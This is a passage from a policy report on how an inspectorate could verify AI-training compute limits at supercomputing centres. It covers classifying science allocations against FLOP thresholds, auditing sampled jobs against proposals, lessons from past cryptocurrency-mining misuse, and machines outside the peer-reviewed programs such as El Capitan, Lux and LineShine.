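The riboswitch project is harder to sort because it mixes simulation and training. Jean-Philip Piquemal's team will first run quantum simulations of RNA and metal ions, then train a foundation model called FeNNix-Bio on the results. The simulations may well take most of the time, but the public summary doesn't give the split. If the milestone table listed 100,000 node-hours for training, that would be about 1.7×10^23 FLOP. The training would pass the budget test on its own, and the inspector would only have to confirm the split.

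AuroraGPT is the clearest case for inspection. Its team plans models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. If a 400-billion-parameter model used all its parameters for every token, its training would pass 10^24 FLOP, the strictest draft limit, after about 420 billion tokens and only a fifth of the Aurora award. A declared science project could therefore break that limit by carrying out its plan. Training such a model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take about four times as many node-hours as the award provides.

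### Hard cases

Five projects with 290,000 node-hours each would all pass the budget test, but together they could support a run of 2.4×10^24 FLOP. An inspectorate might look for groups of projects that share people, but a lot of ordinary science projects share people too. Rick Stevens, who leads AuroraGPT, is also a co-investigator on two drug-discovery projects, and the three projects together hold 4.3 million node-hours on Aurora. Junqi Yin of Oak Ridge works on both the clinical model and a foundation model for turbulence. Shared names are a reason to look more closely, but the inspectorate should add the budgets together only if the projects train the same model or continue training from one another's saved copies of a model.

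**Awards over several years.** A team that trained one model for 200,000 node-hours a year would pass every annual test but still reach 10^24 FLOP at the end of the third year. The inspectorate therefore has to keep a running total for each model. This matters for AuroraGPT, whose 2026 award is a renewal. Silvia Crivelli's team has also used an earlier INCITE award to train two clinical models, with 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters. The total for the planned 100-billion-parameter model should start at zero unless it builds on an earlier model, in which case it should include that model's training.

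**Further training of an existing model.** Daniel Jacobson's team will adapt Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to reason about networks of genes and proteins. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower limit for further training than for new models: 10^23 FLOP, or about 60,000 node-hours on Frontier. The team's award is twelve times that limit, but checking it only against the limit for new models would make a serious breach look borderline.

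An inspector can also overestimate a project's computing by counting all of a model's parameters. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, so 10^23 FLOP would cover nearly a trillion tokens of further training. Someone who counted all 400 billion would calculate only 42 billion tokens and might accuse the team of breaking the limit when it was well below it.

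**Uncertain utilisation.** Pei Zhang's turbulence project has 650,000 node-hours on Frontier, which could support 1.07×10^24 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation. But its fact sheet reports a measured speed of 1.1×10^18 FLOP/s on 32,768 GPUs. If the team counted eight GPUs per node, as Frontier's software does, it used 4,096 nodes and reached about 18 percent of peak. At that rate the whole award would provide only 6.3×10^23 FLOP. The project would still need inspection because that is more than half the limit, but a breach is much less likely. A team could improve its code during the year, so the inspectorate should ask for a new measurement before relying on the old one.

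The budget test assumes that a team uses its whole award to train one model. The AuroraGPT team could instead spread 5×10^24 FLOP over ten models, each at half the strictest limit, and comply with a rule that applies to single runs. Inspectors would clear such a project once the team showed that the runs were separate.

### What the forms should ask

INCITE refers AI applicants to a Department of Energy report on AI for science to help them explain why their research matters. The application already asks applicants to list their software and their milestones with node-hours, but it would need a few more fields for an inspectorate to decide most of these cases from the file.

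| New field | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Node-hours for training, simulation and running finished models | Mixed projects such as the riboswitch award |
| Planned FLOP for each training run | Whether any single run exceeds the limit |
| Parameters in total, and parameters used per token | Models such as Maverick |
| Number of training tokens, counting repeated passes | Whether the planned FLOP figure is plausible |
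| Starting model and the computing already spent on it | Further training and awards over several years |
| Other awards that will train the same model | Pooled awards |
| What happens to the trained weights | Whether someone could continue the training elsewhere |

Whether the clinical model stays within the strictest limit depends on the number of training tokens. Crivelli's team has health records from millions of veterans, and a typical patient's history is more than 126,000 tokens long. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten million histories of that length would take about 7.6×10^23 FLOP for each pass through the data. One pass would be within the limit, but two would exceed it. The public summary gives neither the number of patients nor the number of passes.

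Weights are the trained values of a model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can train the model further. Jacobson's fact sheet includes a promise to open the resulting models for scientific use. An inspector could download such a model and check its size, but another group could also download it and continue the training on an undeclared machine. Weights trained on medical records are more likely to stay private, so an inspector would have to examine them at the facility. The project team should therefore state on the form whether it will publish, keep or delete the weights, and who will hold copies.

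An applicant could lie in any of these fields, but the answers should be consistent with one another and with the budget. Suppose a team declared a 100-billion-parameter model and 500 billion tokens, which comes to 3×10^23 FLOP, and asked for 700,000 node-hours on Frontier. The implied utilisation would be about 8 percent. The team might have slow software, plan many test runs, or intend to train for much longer than it declared. An inspector could ask for an explanation before the first job ran.

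## Auditing jobs against the proposals behind them

Sorting projects by their proposals can't catch a team that leaves forbidden training out of its proposal. To catch such a team, somebody has to look at the jobs it ran. Suppose for now that the facility is honest and its job records are accurate, but that any of its users might be lying. (A state that forges the facility's own records poses a harder problem.)

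Oak Ridge's yearly assessment checks whether projects used too much or too little of their allocated time, but not whether their jobs matched their proposals. Abraham and colleagues report that staff closely monitor how fast projects use their time. A team that proposed other work but trained a language model would still pass if it used its time at a steady pace all year.

### The steps of an audit

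1. The facility gives the inspectorate a copy of the job records, with each project's proposal, award and current milestone table. Inspectors add up the node-hours and confirm that they match the facility's total.
2. The inspectorate draws a random sample of jobs. It does this after receiving the records, so that nobody can tidy up the entries it picks.
3. An inspector compares each sampled job with its project's file, starting with the cheapest comparisons.
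4. If something doesn't fit, the inspector asks the team to explain it and tests the explanation against evidence that the team doesn't control.
5. The inspectorate reports how many jobs it checked, how many matched their files, how many it cleared after asking questions, and how many node-hours remain in doubt.

Inspectors should repeat these steps every month or so, because teams delete files and students leave. Auditing 261 jobs a year means checking about 22 a month.

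The fourth step needs independent evidence because a dishonest team can forge its answers. In its September 2014 report, the Office of Inspector General at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university supercomputers, described the indictment of two Florida scientists over a scheme to obtain about $10 million in research awards (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2024). The indictment alleged that they had used false letters of support and had answered investigators with backdated and fabricated documents. An inspector should therefore take a job's input and output files from the facility's storage rather than ask the team for copies.

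### Sampling by node-hour

Financial auditors often give every dollar, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. A million-dollar invoice is then a thousand times as likely to be selected as a thousand-dollar one. An inspectorate can select jobs the same way, giving every node-hour an equal chance.

One way to choose which jobs to inspect is to list them in any order and number their node-hours consecutively. Frontier's jobs in 2024 would take up the numbers from 1 to 72,453,223. A computer picks a number at random, and an inspector checks the job that contains it. A job that held 500 nodes for six hours takes up 3,000 numbers, so each draw has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of selecting it.

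Picking jobs with equal probability would work much worse than picking them in proportion to their node-hours. Suppose a machine the size of Frontier ran 400,000 jobs in a year, and a user diverted 827,000 node-hours in 40 large ones. An inspector who checked 261 jobs chosen with equal probability would have a 2.6 percent chance of picking at least one of the 40. If the inspector chose the 261 in proportion to node-hours, the chance would be 95 percent. Splitting the work into thousands of small jobs wouldn't help the user, because together they would still use the same number of node-hours.

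An inspectorate with access to the running machine could draw the same kind of sample by picking a random node at a random moment. The inspector could then see which program was running before anyone could delete it. On Frontier in 2024, about 13 percent of such draws would have landed on idle nodes, so checking 261 jobs would have taken about 301 draws. The inspector could use the extra draws to check whether idle nodes really are idle.

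### How many jobs to check

If a share *f* of the node-hours went to a forbidden purpose, one draw misses all of it with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* draws include at least one diverted job is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*), which is close to 3 ÷ *f* when *f* is small. On Frontier's 2024 use, 3.5 million diverted node-hours would be 4.8 percent, and the inspectorate would need 61 checks. To catch a single diverted award of 827,000 node-hours, the published average for INCITE projects on Frontier in 2026, it would need 261. (The lower average of 740,000 would require 292.)

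These figures assume that inspectors recognise every diverted job they examine. If disguises work half the time, each draw is half as likely to expose a diverted job, and *f* ÷ 2 replaces *f* in the formula.

| Diverted node-hours | Training they could support | Checks if inspectors recognise every diverted job | Checks if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 5.8×10^24 FLOP | 61 | 123 |
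| 3 million | 5×10^24 FLOP | 71 | 144 |
| 827,000 | 1.4×10^24 FLOP | 261 | 524 |
| 600,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 361 | 723 |
| 300,000 | 5×10^23 FLOP | 723 | 1,446 |

As with sorting, the amount of work depends largely on the limit in the agreement. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, an inspectorate would need between 71 and 144 checks to detect half that amount. Under the strictest draft, it would need about ten times as many. If a check took one inspector a day, 261 checks would take one person about a year, and 1,446 would take a team of five or six about as long.

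The inspectorate can make fewer checks by leaving out projects with total budgets too small to matter and projects it already inspects individually. If the remaining projects had used half of Frontier's time in 2024, the inspectorate could have caught a diverted award of 827,000 node-hours with about 130 checks instead of 261.

### When the formula fails

The calculation covers only jobs in the records, so if the accounts omit a job because it has no end record, inspectors can never draw it. The draws also have to be unpredictable. If inspectors always came in March, a user could train a model in April and have most of a year to remove the evidence.

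The assumption about disguises is probably the weakest. The last column of the table treats the checks as independent, so a disguise that survives one may fail the next. But a team would probably use the same disguise for every job. If there were a 50 percent chance that the disguise defeated the inspectors' methods altogether, 261 checks would catch the team about 47 percent of the time, and no number of checks could raise that above 50 percent. Adding a second kind of comparison would then help the inspectorate more than enlarging the sample.

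The inspectors could measure their own success rate by asking a trusted team to run disguised training jobs without telling them which ones they were. If the inspectors recognised 20 out of 40, their true rate would probably lie between about 34 and 66 percent. They would then need somewhere between 400 and 770 checks to catch the average award.

Inspectors will also suspect some honest users. If they suspected 2 percent of honest jobs, an audit of 524 jobs would produce about ten false alarms. The inspectorate needs time to resolve these before it reports, or facilities will soon stop taking its findings seriously.

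An audit that finds nothing only sets an upper limit on how much computing time anyone could have diverted. If inspectors made 261 checks, found no diverted use, and would have recognized it whenever they checked it, they could say with 95 percent confidence that diverted use came to less than 827,000 node-hours. On Frontier, an amount just under that limit would still be enough for a run above 10^24 FLOP.

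### Comparing a job with its file

Suppose the auditor draws a fluid-dynamics job that held 2,000 nodes for ten hours, or 20,000 node-hours. In its milestone table, the project commits to running forty turbulence simulations by the end of June, using 200,000 node-hours and a named code. At that rate, the job should have completed about four simulations. If it was training an AI model instead, it could have done about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, and thirty such jobs would reach the strictest limit.

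The inspector can first check the job's size, length and date against the plan. This takes a few minutes and doesn't disturb the team. It will catch a careless user, but a careful one can match the number of nodes and hours in the proposal. Honest projects also depart from their plans. From October 2024, for example, Oak Ridge encouraged overruns by waiving its usual penalties for INCITE projects that had exceeded their budgets by less than 25 percent.

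Job size is also weak evidence of the type of calculation. INCITE accepts projects that need its machines to run large collections of loosely connected simulations, so one very large job may contain thousands of small, independent runs. In other projects, thousands of nodes work on one problem and constantly exchange data, as they do in a large training run.

**Software.** The inspector can compare the program that ran with the software list in the proposal. Since users can rename programs, the facility could record a checksum of each program that runs, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The inspector would compile the declared source code and check whether the checksums matched. However, the same source code can produce different files on different machines. When British computing centres circulated checksums for an intruder's programs in 2020, they warned each other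 that versions compiled elsewhere might not match.

Inspectors could save time by concentrating on programs that users install themselves. Oak Ridge tags the software packages on Frontier to show who provides each one, so inspectors could check the facility's standard packages less closely. If a project that declared no AI uses an AI framework, inspectors would have reason to ask why, though many simulation codes now use small neural networks for part of the calculation.

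**Stored output.** The milestone table includes the storage that each milestone should need. If the fluid-dynamics team expected to keep 50 terabytes and its folders are nearly empty, the inspector has reason to ask why. Looking for unexpectedly large files works badly, because a model with 90 billion parameters takes up only about 180 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. INCITE asks for special justification only when a project's temporary files exceed a petabyte, more than 5,000 times as much. So an inspector has to open the files to see whether they contain a flow field, which takes a few hours and some knowledge of the subject.

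The files must also still exist. Oak Ridge has begun using software that can automatically purge old data from the storage system serving Frontier. It was also closing its old tape archive and gave users until 31 January 2025 to move their data. An inspector who started on the 2024 jobs in spring 2025 could have found that an honest team no longer had its output.

**Energy use.** A job's power readings can show whether it behaved like the project's earlier jobs. They cost little to collect if the facility already meters each node. INCITE lets AI applicants include power profiles as evidence of performance, and it could ask simulation teams for the same. Oak Ridge's FORGE benchmark trains language models on scientific text and measures energy efficiency. Inspectors could run it on part of the machine to record the power pattern of training. A job that matched the pattern would justify a closer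 look, but the match, like Kestrel's energy estimates, wouldn't identify the program.

In an **interview**, the inspector might ask the principal investigator what the job was for, then separately ask the person who submitted it. This takes perhaps half a day, including preparation, and requires a specialist who would notice a wrong answer. A practised liar could get through, but the interview commits the team to an account that inspectors can test, for example by asking which of the four simulations failed and then checking the output.

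Repeating part of a job from its saved files gives the most convincing comparison. A one-hour rerun on 2,000 nodes would use 2,000 node-hours. Rerunning all 261 sampled jobs at that size would use 522,000 node-hours, almost two-thirds of an average award, while twenty reruns would use only 40,000. Inspectors should therefore rerun only the doubtful cases.

A rerun can test the hours as well as the purpose. Suppose a team reports that it ran four simulations in ten hours. If the code completes 40 percent of a simulation in one hour, the report is right. If it completes a whole simulation in one hour, the original job needed only four hours, and the team has to explain the other six. The results may not agree to the last digit, because parallel programs can add numbers in a different order each time and small differences grow quickly in turbulent flows. The inspector should compare averages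 and running times, and agree on the tolerance before starting.

### Publications as evidence

Published papers are the only records in the file that people outside the facility and the project can read. A team that applies to INCITE again has to list its papers from earlier awards, and may include only those that acknowledge INCITE or the computing facilities. An inspector could start from that list and look in each paper for the code, the size of the calculations and the machine used.

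Sometimes a result contains enough detail to identify the job that produced it. Abraham and colleagues reproduce an image from a NASA simulation of supersonic flow that ran on 33,880 GPUs, or 90 percent of Frontier. At four GPUs per node, that is 8,470 nodes, and very few jobs in a year are that large. An inspector should be able to find the job in the records and confirm its date and project. The caption doesn't give the running time, so the inspector would have to get the node-hours from the job records.

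Papers are usually published too late for an annual audit. Oak Ridge staff ran a record-breaking benchmark on Frontier in 2024, and their paper on it was still at the submission stage in April 2025, even though the project was short and its result obvious. A team that finishes its simulations in December may need another year to analyse them and more time for peer review. The inspectorate should keep a sampled job's file open for two or three years and add papers as they appear, without delaying its report.

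Some honest work never produces a paper, and treating a missing paper as evidence of cheating would punish risky research, which these programs exist partly to support.

More seriously, a paper proves that a team did some of the work, but not how much computing time it took. Suppose a dishonest team used 80,000 of its 827,000 node-hours for real simulations and published three good papers about them. The other 747,000 node-hours could support about 1.2×10^24 FLOP of training, above the strictest limit, and the project's publication record would still look excellent. The team could also do the published work on another machine, or credit the same paper to several awards.

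An inspector can narrow this gap by estimating the computing behind each paper. If a paper reports forty simulations and the scaling data in the proposal imply 5,000 node-hours for each, the paper accounts for about 200,000 node-hours, which is a rough minimum for honest use. The team then has to explain the other 627,000. Test runs, failed jobs and unpublished results might well make up most of those hours, and stored output can help to confirm that they took place.

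Inspectors would also need to know how much a project normally publishes for the computing time it uses. Abraham and colleagues summarise the facility's unique publications for 2012 to 2024, but a total for the whole facility can't show whether one project published suspiciously little. An inspectorate could build a baseline for each field by matching several years of papers to projects and comparing the number of papers with the node-hours used. Every acknowledgement would need to include the project's number, as EuroHPC requires. An INCITE team can acknowledge the facility without identifying its award, so the inspector would have to work out which award supplied the computing time.

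### How past misuse came to light

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of these methods because it resembles forbidden training. In both, a user diverts computing time meant for science to a long, repetitive calculation with some outside value.

In the best-documented American case, an authorised user mined bitcoins at two NSF-funded supercomputing centres, using time that the centres had allocated to NSF projects. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) reports that staff at one centre noticed odd behaviour in the researcher's account one weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They suspected that somebody had stolen the account, so they cut the connection and contacted the user. The user described the work as research, but that didn't fit what staff then found running.

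The centre warned the others, and a second centre found mining under the same account. The user's home institution later found that another currency, Litecoin, had been mined on its own computers. The user had used more than $152,000 of computing to generate about 78 bitcoins. In its report for March 2014, the NSF Office of Inspector General (2022) valued the coins at $8,000 to $10,000. Neither source gives the date when the mining began. The allocations helped establish that the use was improper, but an unusual network connection had exposed it.

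The Australian research agency CSIRO called the police after detecting that its systems' performance was seriously impaired, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). A contractor hired in January 2018 had been using the systems to mine cryptocurrency. Police searched the contractor's home that March, so the scheme lasted three months at most. It earned about $9,400 and cost CSIRO at least $76,000. The police account doesn't mention allocation records.

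Three employees of a Russian nuclear weapons centre in the closed city of Sarov mined bitcoin for longer. According to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), they did so between May and September 2017, mostly at night on unused computers. OFM's *Russian scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'* (2018) reported that an attempt to connect the centre's isolated supercomputer to the internet had alerted its security department. If that attempt ended the scheme, the mining had lasted about five months. Neither account mentions allocation records, which would probably have been little help because unused computers have no project file to check the mining against.

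It is less clear what happened at European centres in May 2020. Intruders used stolen login keys to move from one research machine to another. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* lists victims in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere. A European security team reported that the purpose was mining, but the University of Edinburgh, which ran the British national supercomputer ARCHER, denied that its own incident was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

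Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives the timeline at the University of Bath, where he led the response. The university's machine was under attack from 3 May. A warning about ARCHER arrived late on 11 May, with a subject line that conveyed little urgency, and staff took Bath's machine offline two days later. ARCHER had learned of the attack indirectly. The German centre at Jülich told the supplier Cray's German office, which told its British office, which told Edinburgh. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage for something else.

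Davenport doesn't mention allocation records either, and comparing jobs with proposals could have been misleading. The intruders worked through other people's accounts, so any jobs they ran would have appeared under an innocent team's project. An inspector who finds a forbidden job should therefore check how its user logged in before accusing the principal investigator. Davenport also reports that one of the intruders' files was probably a toolkit for altering logs. Even an honest facility can end up with false records, so it should copy its job records every day to a separate computer that users can't reach.

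A more recent intrusion lasted much longer. Attackers took over dozens of servers at a site in the computing grid that serves CERN's experiments and mined cryptocurrency for months before anyone detected them in October 2024, according to CERN's *Computer Security*. The site was still offline four months later. CERN estimated the damage at 30 to 40 months of staff time and a tenth of the site's investment in computing. Its account doesn't identify the clue that led to the discovery or mention allocation records.

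Where the trigger for discovery is known, it was therefore mostly security monitoring or a warning from another centre. This is weak evidence against auditing, because nobody seems to have tried comparing the jobs with proposals first. The cases are also a biased sample, since they exclude mining that nobody discovered.

The sampling described earlier would probably have missed thefts of this size anyway. If a miner used 0.1 percent of a machine's time, 261 checks would have only a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the mining jobs. Security staff would still be responsible for catching small-scale misuse, because the audit is designed to find large training runs.

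Those staff might find training harder to spot than mining. Miners usually stay in contact with an outside network, and that contact exposed the NSF user. A training team can copy its data onto the machine once and then work without an outside connection. Training a 90-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 7 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token, and many simulation projects move more data than that.

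An inspector general could in principle run the kind of audit that these cases lacked. The NSF office listed ten reports of its own for the six months to March 2014. Judging by their titles, they covered financial statements, information security, a high-speed network, purchase cards and administrative costs, and none checked whether supercomputer time had gone to its approved purpose. The purchase-card audit suggests that such a check could uncover misuse, since it led to an investigation and a former employee had to repay $77,803 for theft. The bitcoin case reached the same office only because the computing centres had found the mining themselves.

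That case also shows why an AI agreement should define a breach by what a job computed. The user had a valid login, and the investigators didn't find enough evidence of unauthorised access for a prosecution. They recommended a three-year ban from federal awards, but the case ended in a voluntary exclusion and community service. A researcher who trained a forbidden model on a properly awarded allocation could also argue that their access was authorised, unless the terms of the award made undeclared training itself a violation.

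## Computing time and machines outside the programs

An inspector can compare a job with its proposal only if somebody wrote one. Frontier has no published project list for staff and vendor jobs, and national bodies hold the files for at least half of the computing time on EuroHPC machines. Some other machines are entirely outside INCITE, ALCC and EuroHPC, including some at Oak Ridge itself.

### Neighbours at Oak Ridge

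Oak Ridge runs supercomputers for two other sponsors. The Air Force's weather service has had two machines, Fawbush and Miller, since early 2021 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2022). They provide weather prediction for the Department of Defense, and the laboratory describes the service as fully redundant, so forecasts should continue if one machine fails. The other sponsor, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), runs climate models on a machine called Gaea.

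These sponsors decide for themselves what to run, so an inspector shouldn't expect INCITE proposals or ALCC milestone tables, but there should still be job records. Abraham and colleagues mention that the Air Force pair uses Slurm, the scheduler that produced Kestrel's public records. An inspectorate could get users, dates and node-hours from Oak Ridge, but it would have to ask the sponsor what the jobs were for.

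It could probably leave Gaea alone. Abraham and colleagues put the combined peak speed of Gaea's old and new systems at just over 20 petaflops, or 2×10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, Gaea would have to run continuously for about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest draft limit. The Air Force pair deserves more attention, mainly because a backup machine may be idle much of the time.

### Weapons laboratories

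El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the fastest listed computer in the United States and is used mainly for the nuclear weapons program. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the June announcement of a twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, gives its speed on the mixed-precision benchmark as 16.7×10^18 FLOP/s. That is 42 percent of the combined speed of the Department of Energy's three exascale machines, El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier. A training run at El Capitan's benchmark speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours.

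The rules for assigning time on such machines are partly public. *Advanced Technology System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2015) describes a series of six-month campaigns. The three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, each normally get a third of every machine. Each laboratory reviews its own proposals and sends a list to a joint executive committee for approval. The laboratories' computing executives keep 15 percent of the year's time for urgent work. The host laboratory reports use by project every month and briefs the department's weapons agency on the simulations once a year. The campaigns were still running a decade later. *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) gives September 2025 as the expected start of production for the twentieth.

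The government could therefore account for El Capitan's node-hours about as easily as Frontier's. But it could hardly show foreign inspectors the weapons simulations behind the numbers, and the safeguards on nuclear material offer little precedent because they cover a state's peaceful activities. An inspectorate might have to treat the whole year's use as a residual. At its benchmark speed, El Capitan would do about 5×10^26 FLOP in a year, more than twice the estimate for one of the largest training runs of 2026. Even the internal reports may have gaps, because the 2015 rules let laboratories run "standby" jobs when no campaign needs the nodes, and this use doesn't count towards any approved project.

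Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also has unclassified machines and lists Tuolumne among the largest of them. Its researchers can compete each year for Grand Challenge awards, which resemble INCITE on a smaller scale. The top awards are up to 200,000 node-hours, according to the laboratory.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Allocations* describes several other ways to get computing time. A project can buy a block of time, or help pay for a machine and keep a share of it for as long as it runs. Researchers with internal funding apply separately. Foreign citizens need an approved computer security plan before they get access, and people from countries that the United States considers sensitive can't routinely use the more powerful systems. An international inspectorate would need an exception to those rules to inspect even the unclassified work.

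### Lux and its paying partners

The Department of Energy's newest AI machines belong to the Genesis Mission, its effort to connect supercomputers, quantum computers and AI with research facilities at all 17 national laboratories. The first large addition is Lux, which the department and AMD paid for together and Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates. The laboratory gives half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year to Genesis projects. The other half is for paid use, including AMD's own development and testing, and AMD can offer part of it to new partners.

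Here a company does hold a large share. A customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours for a six-month commitment. That is far fewer node-hours than an average INCITE award, but Lux's nodes are much faster than Frontier's. Each node has eight chips, each with a peak of 5×10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, the format Oak Ridge quotes for training. At 30 percent hardware utilisation, one node-hour would provide about 4.3×10^19 FLOP, or 26 times as much as on Frontier.

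The smallest purchase could then support a run of 7.6×10^24 FLOP, more than seven times the strictest limit. If the customer trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which usually runs at half the speed, the run would still be nearly four times that limit. Paid projects can start in any month and last up to five years, and a customer can spend its node-hours on single-node jobs or on the whole machine.

Companies used 8.4 million node-hours on Frontier in 2024, roughly an eighth of what the programs used. Of the time allocated to industrial projects, 65 percent came through INCITE, 30 percent through ALCC and 5 percent through discretionary awards, according to Abraham and colleagues. An inspector could therefore expect to find a reviewed proposal for almost all of those hours. A Lux customer also applies to Oak Ridge, but the main document may well be a contract that gives the number of node-hours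 and the price.

Lux has more than 500 nodes, which could provide at least 4.4 million node-hours in a year, but its advertised total is 3.5 million, almost exactly what 400 nodes would provide. Oak Ridge says it may dedicate some nodes to persistent services, which are programs that run continuously. These nodes, together with outages and idle time, probably account for the difference. But at the same assumed speed, the difference of 0.9 million node-hours would amount to nearly 4×10^25 FLOP, so an inspectorate should ask for a list of what accounts for it.

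Slurm's job records might not cover those services. Lux also uses Kubernetes, software that many cloud companies use to run long-lived programs, and Oak Ridge plans to move nodes between the two systems as demand changes. The inspectorate would need both sets of logs and the dates on which each node was moved. Otherwise it could count a node twice or miss it.

Training on Lux may also use data made elsewhere. Oak Ridge advertises that a partner with time on Frontier can write simulation results to the shared storage system and then train on them with Lux. In that case, the Frontier project's file would describe an ordinary simulation, and the training would appear only in Lux's records. Whenever the two machines share data, their declarations should refer to each other.

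### How Genesis projects get time

The Department of Energy had chosen 297 Genesis projects by the end of the program's first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The funded teams also appear to receive computing resources. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), an invitation to an October workshop, offers them these resources and technical expertise to help move their work onto the mission's platform.

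If that is the usual route, the project's file is a research grant application, and its budget may be in dollars, with no node-hours listed for each milestone. An inspectorate would want a supplementary table like INCITE's. Adding one should be easy for future awards but harder for the 297 projects already chosen.

Discovery, a larger machine that should be available at Oak Ridge in 2028, has a more familiar process for its first users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) invited proposals from teams that want to prepare their software for it, and gives the winners time on Frontier in the meantime. Nine projects will go first (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026). The facility's director of science expects these early runs to generate data for AI training, so they too will be simulations, with the model trained later and perhaps elsewhere.

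The American Science Cloud, which the Oak Ridge facility leads, will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to national laboratories, companies and research partners, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*. Someone who downloads a model may never run a job there, so an AI agreement would need another kind of record, a log of who downloaded which model weights.

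### Argonne's machines with Nvidia and Oracle

Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Its companion, Equinox, with 10,000 chips, was due in the first half of 2026. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that the Department of Energy had given no cost or delivery date for Solstice.

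It is unclear how much time the companies will get on Solstice. NVIDIA describes a partnership model with "industry investments and use cases", which suggests the companies will get some time, but it gives no percentage. Oracle will let laboratory researchers use its own AI computing. Those jobs would run on a company's hardware for a public purpose, and the agreement would have to specify who declares them.

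Solstice, unlike Frontier, would be fast enough to train a record-breaking model. Even if its chips were no faster than H100s, which do about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole machine could sustain around 3×10^19 FLOP/s at 30 percent utilisation. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 2×10^26 FLOP, the estimated total for one of this year's largest training runs, in eleven weeks.

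### Whether the programs are losing ground

The peer-reviewed programs' share of the department's training capacity will probably fall. No figure for their share of all the department's computing seems to have been published, but a rough estimate is possible for Oak Ridge and Argonne. At 30 percent utilisation, Frontier could sustain about 4.5×10^18 FLOP/s of training, and Aurora perhaps the same. INCITE and ALCC can together award up to 90 percent of the time on both. Lux adds between 3 and 6×10^18 FLOP/s, depending on the arithmetic, and Solstice would add at least 3×10^19. If neither program got any time on the new machines, their maximum share at the two labs would fall from 90 percent to a little under 20 percent.

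The department could still prevent this by giving the programs a share of Solstice. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) lists only Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter for the year starting July 2026, but Lux wasn't running when the call came out, so its absence is weak evidence that it is outside the programs. Oak Ridge's own division of Lux is better evidence, because it leaves no separate portion for INCITE or ALCC.

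According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who heads the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Whether or not he is right, the programs could keep all their current node-hours and still end up with a much smaller share of the total.

### Japan and Britain

Japan should be one of the easier countries to fit into the American model. Its fastest listed machine, Fugaku, was ninth in the June 2026 ranking. Much of Fugaku's time is allocated through HPCI, a national program that reviews proposals and publishes lists of projects and, later, their reports.

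Britain has set up an AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The resource is for AI research, so a British declaration would need to give the size of each training run, as with EuroHPC's AI modes.

Governments can also pay for computing without owning a machine. In a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025) count vouchers for private cloud services as public compute. With a voucher, a public agency has the application and a company has the record of what ran, so an inspectorate that visited only national supercomputing centres would find neither document.

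### China

For several years, Chinese centres kept most of their newest machines out of the TOP500 ranking, including two that foreign researchers believed had reached exascale by 2021. That changed in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the ranking in first place. It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

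China's return to the list looks partial. It had 18 systems on the November list, which put it seventh, while the United States had 163. That is surprisingly few for a country that can build the world's fastest machine, and other large Chinese systems probably remain unlisted. The ranking includes only systems whose owners choose to submit results. An inspectorate using it in May 2026 to check a Chinese register of supercomputers would not have known to look for LineShine, even though the machine draws about 42 megawatts.

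LineShine also weakens the suggestion that an agreement could handle scientific work by moving it to ordinary processors. The machine has no separate accelerators, yet TOP500 gives its mixed-precision speed as 7.92×10^18 FLOP/s, about 70 percent of Frontier's. At that rate it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours. Real training might be slower, but an inspectorate clearly couldn't exempt a machine just because it uses only ordinary processors.

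LineShine's operator presents it as a machine for AI as well as simulation. People's Daily Online's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), citing the Shenzhen centre, describes it as a breakthrough in combining supercomputing with "intelligent computing", a common Chinese term for AI computing.

These announcements help with an inventory, since they give the machine's location, processors, speed and power, but they don't show who receives time on it. To run about 45,000 processors, the centre must keep some record of jobs, and it presumably takes applications from users. A foreign inspectorate shouldn't assume, however, that outside scientists review those applications or that projects file reports. It would have to ask for the rules first, then for a sample of files from before the negotiations began, which would show what the centre normally collects.

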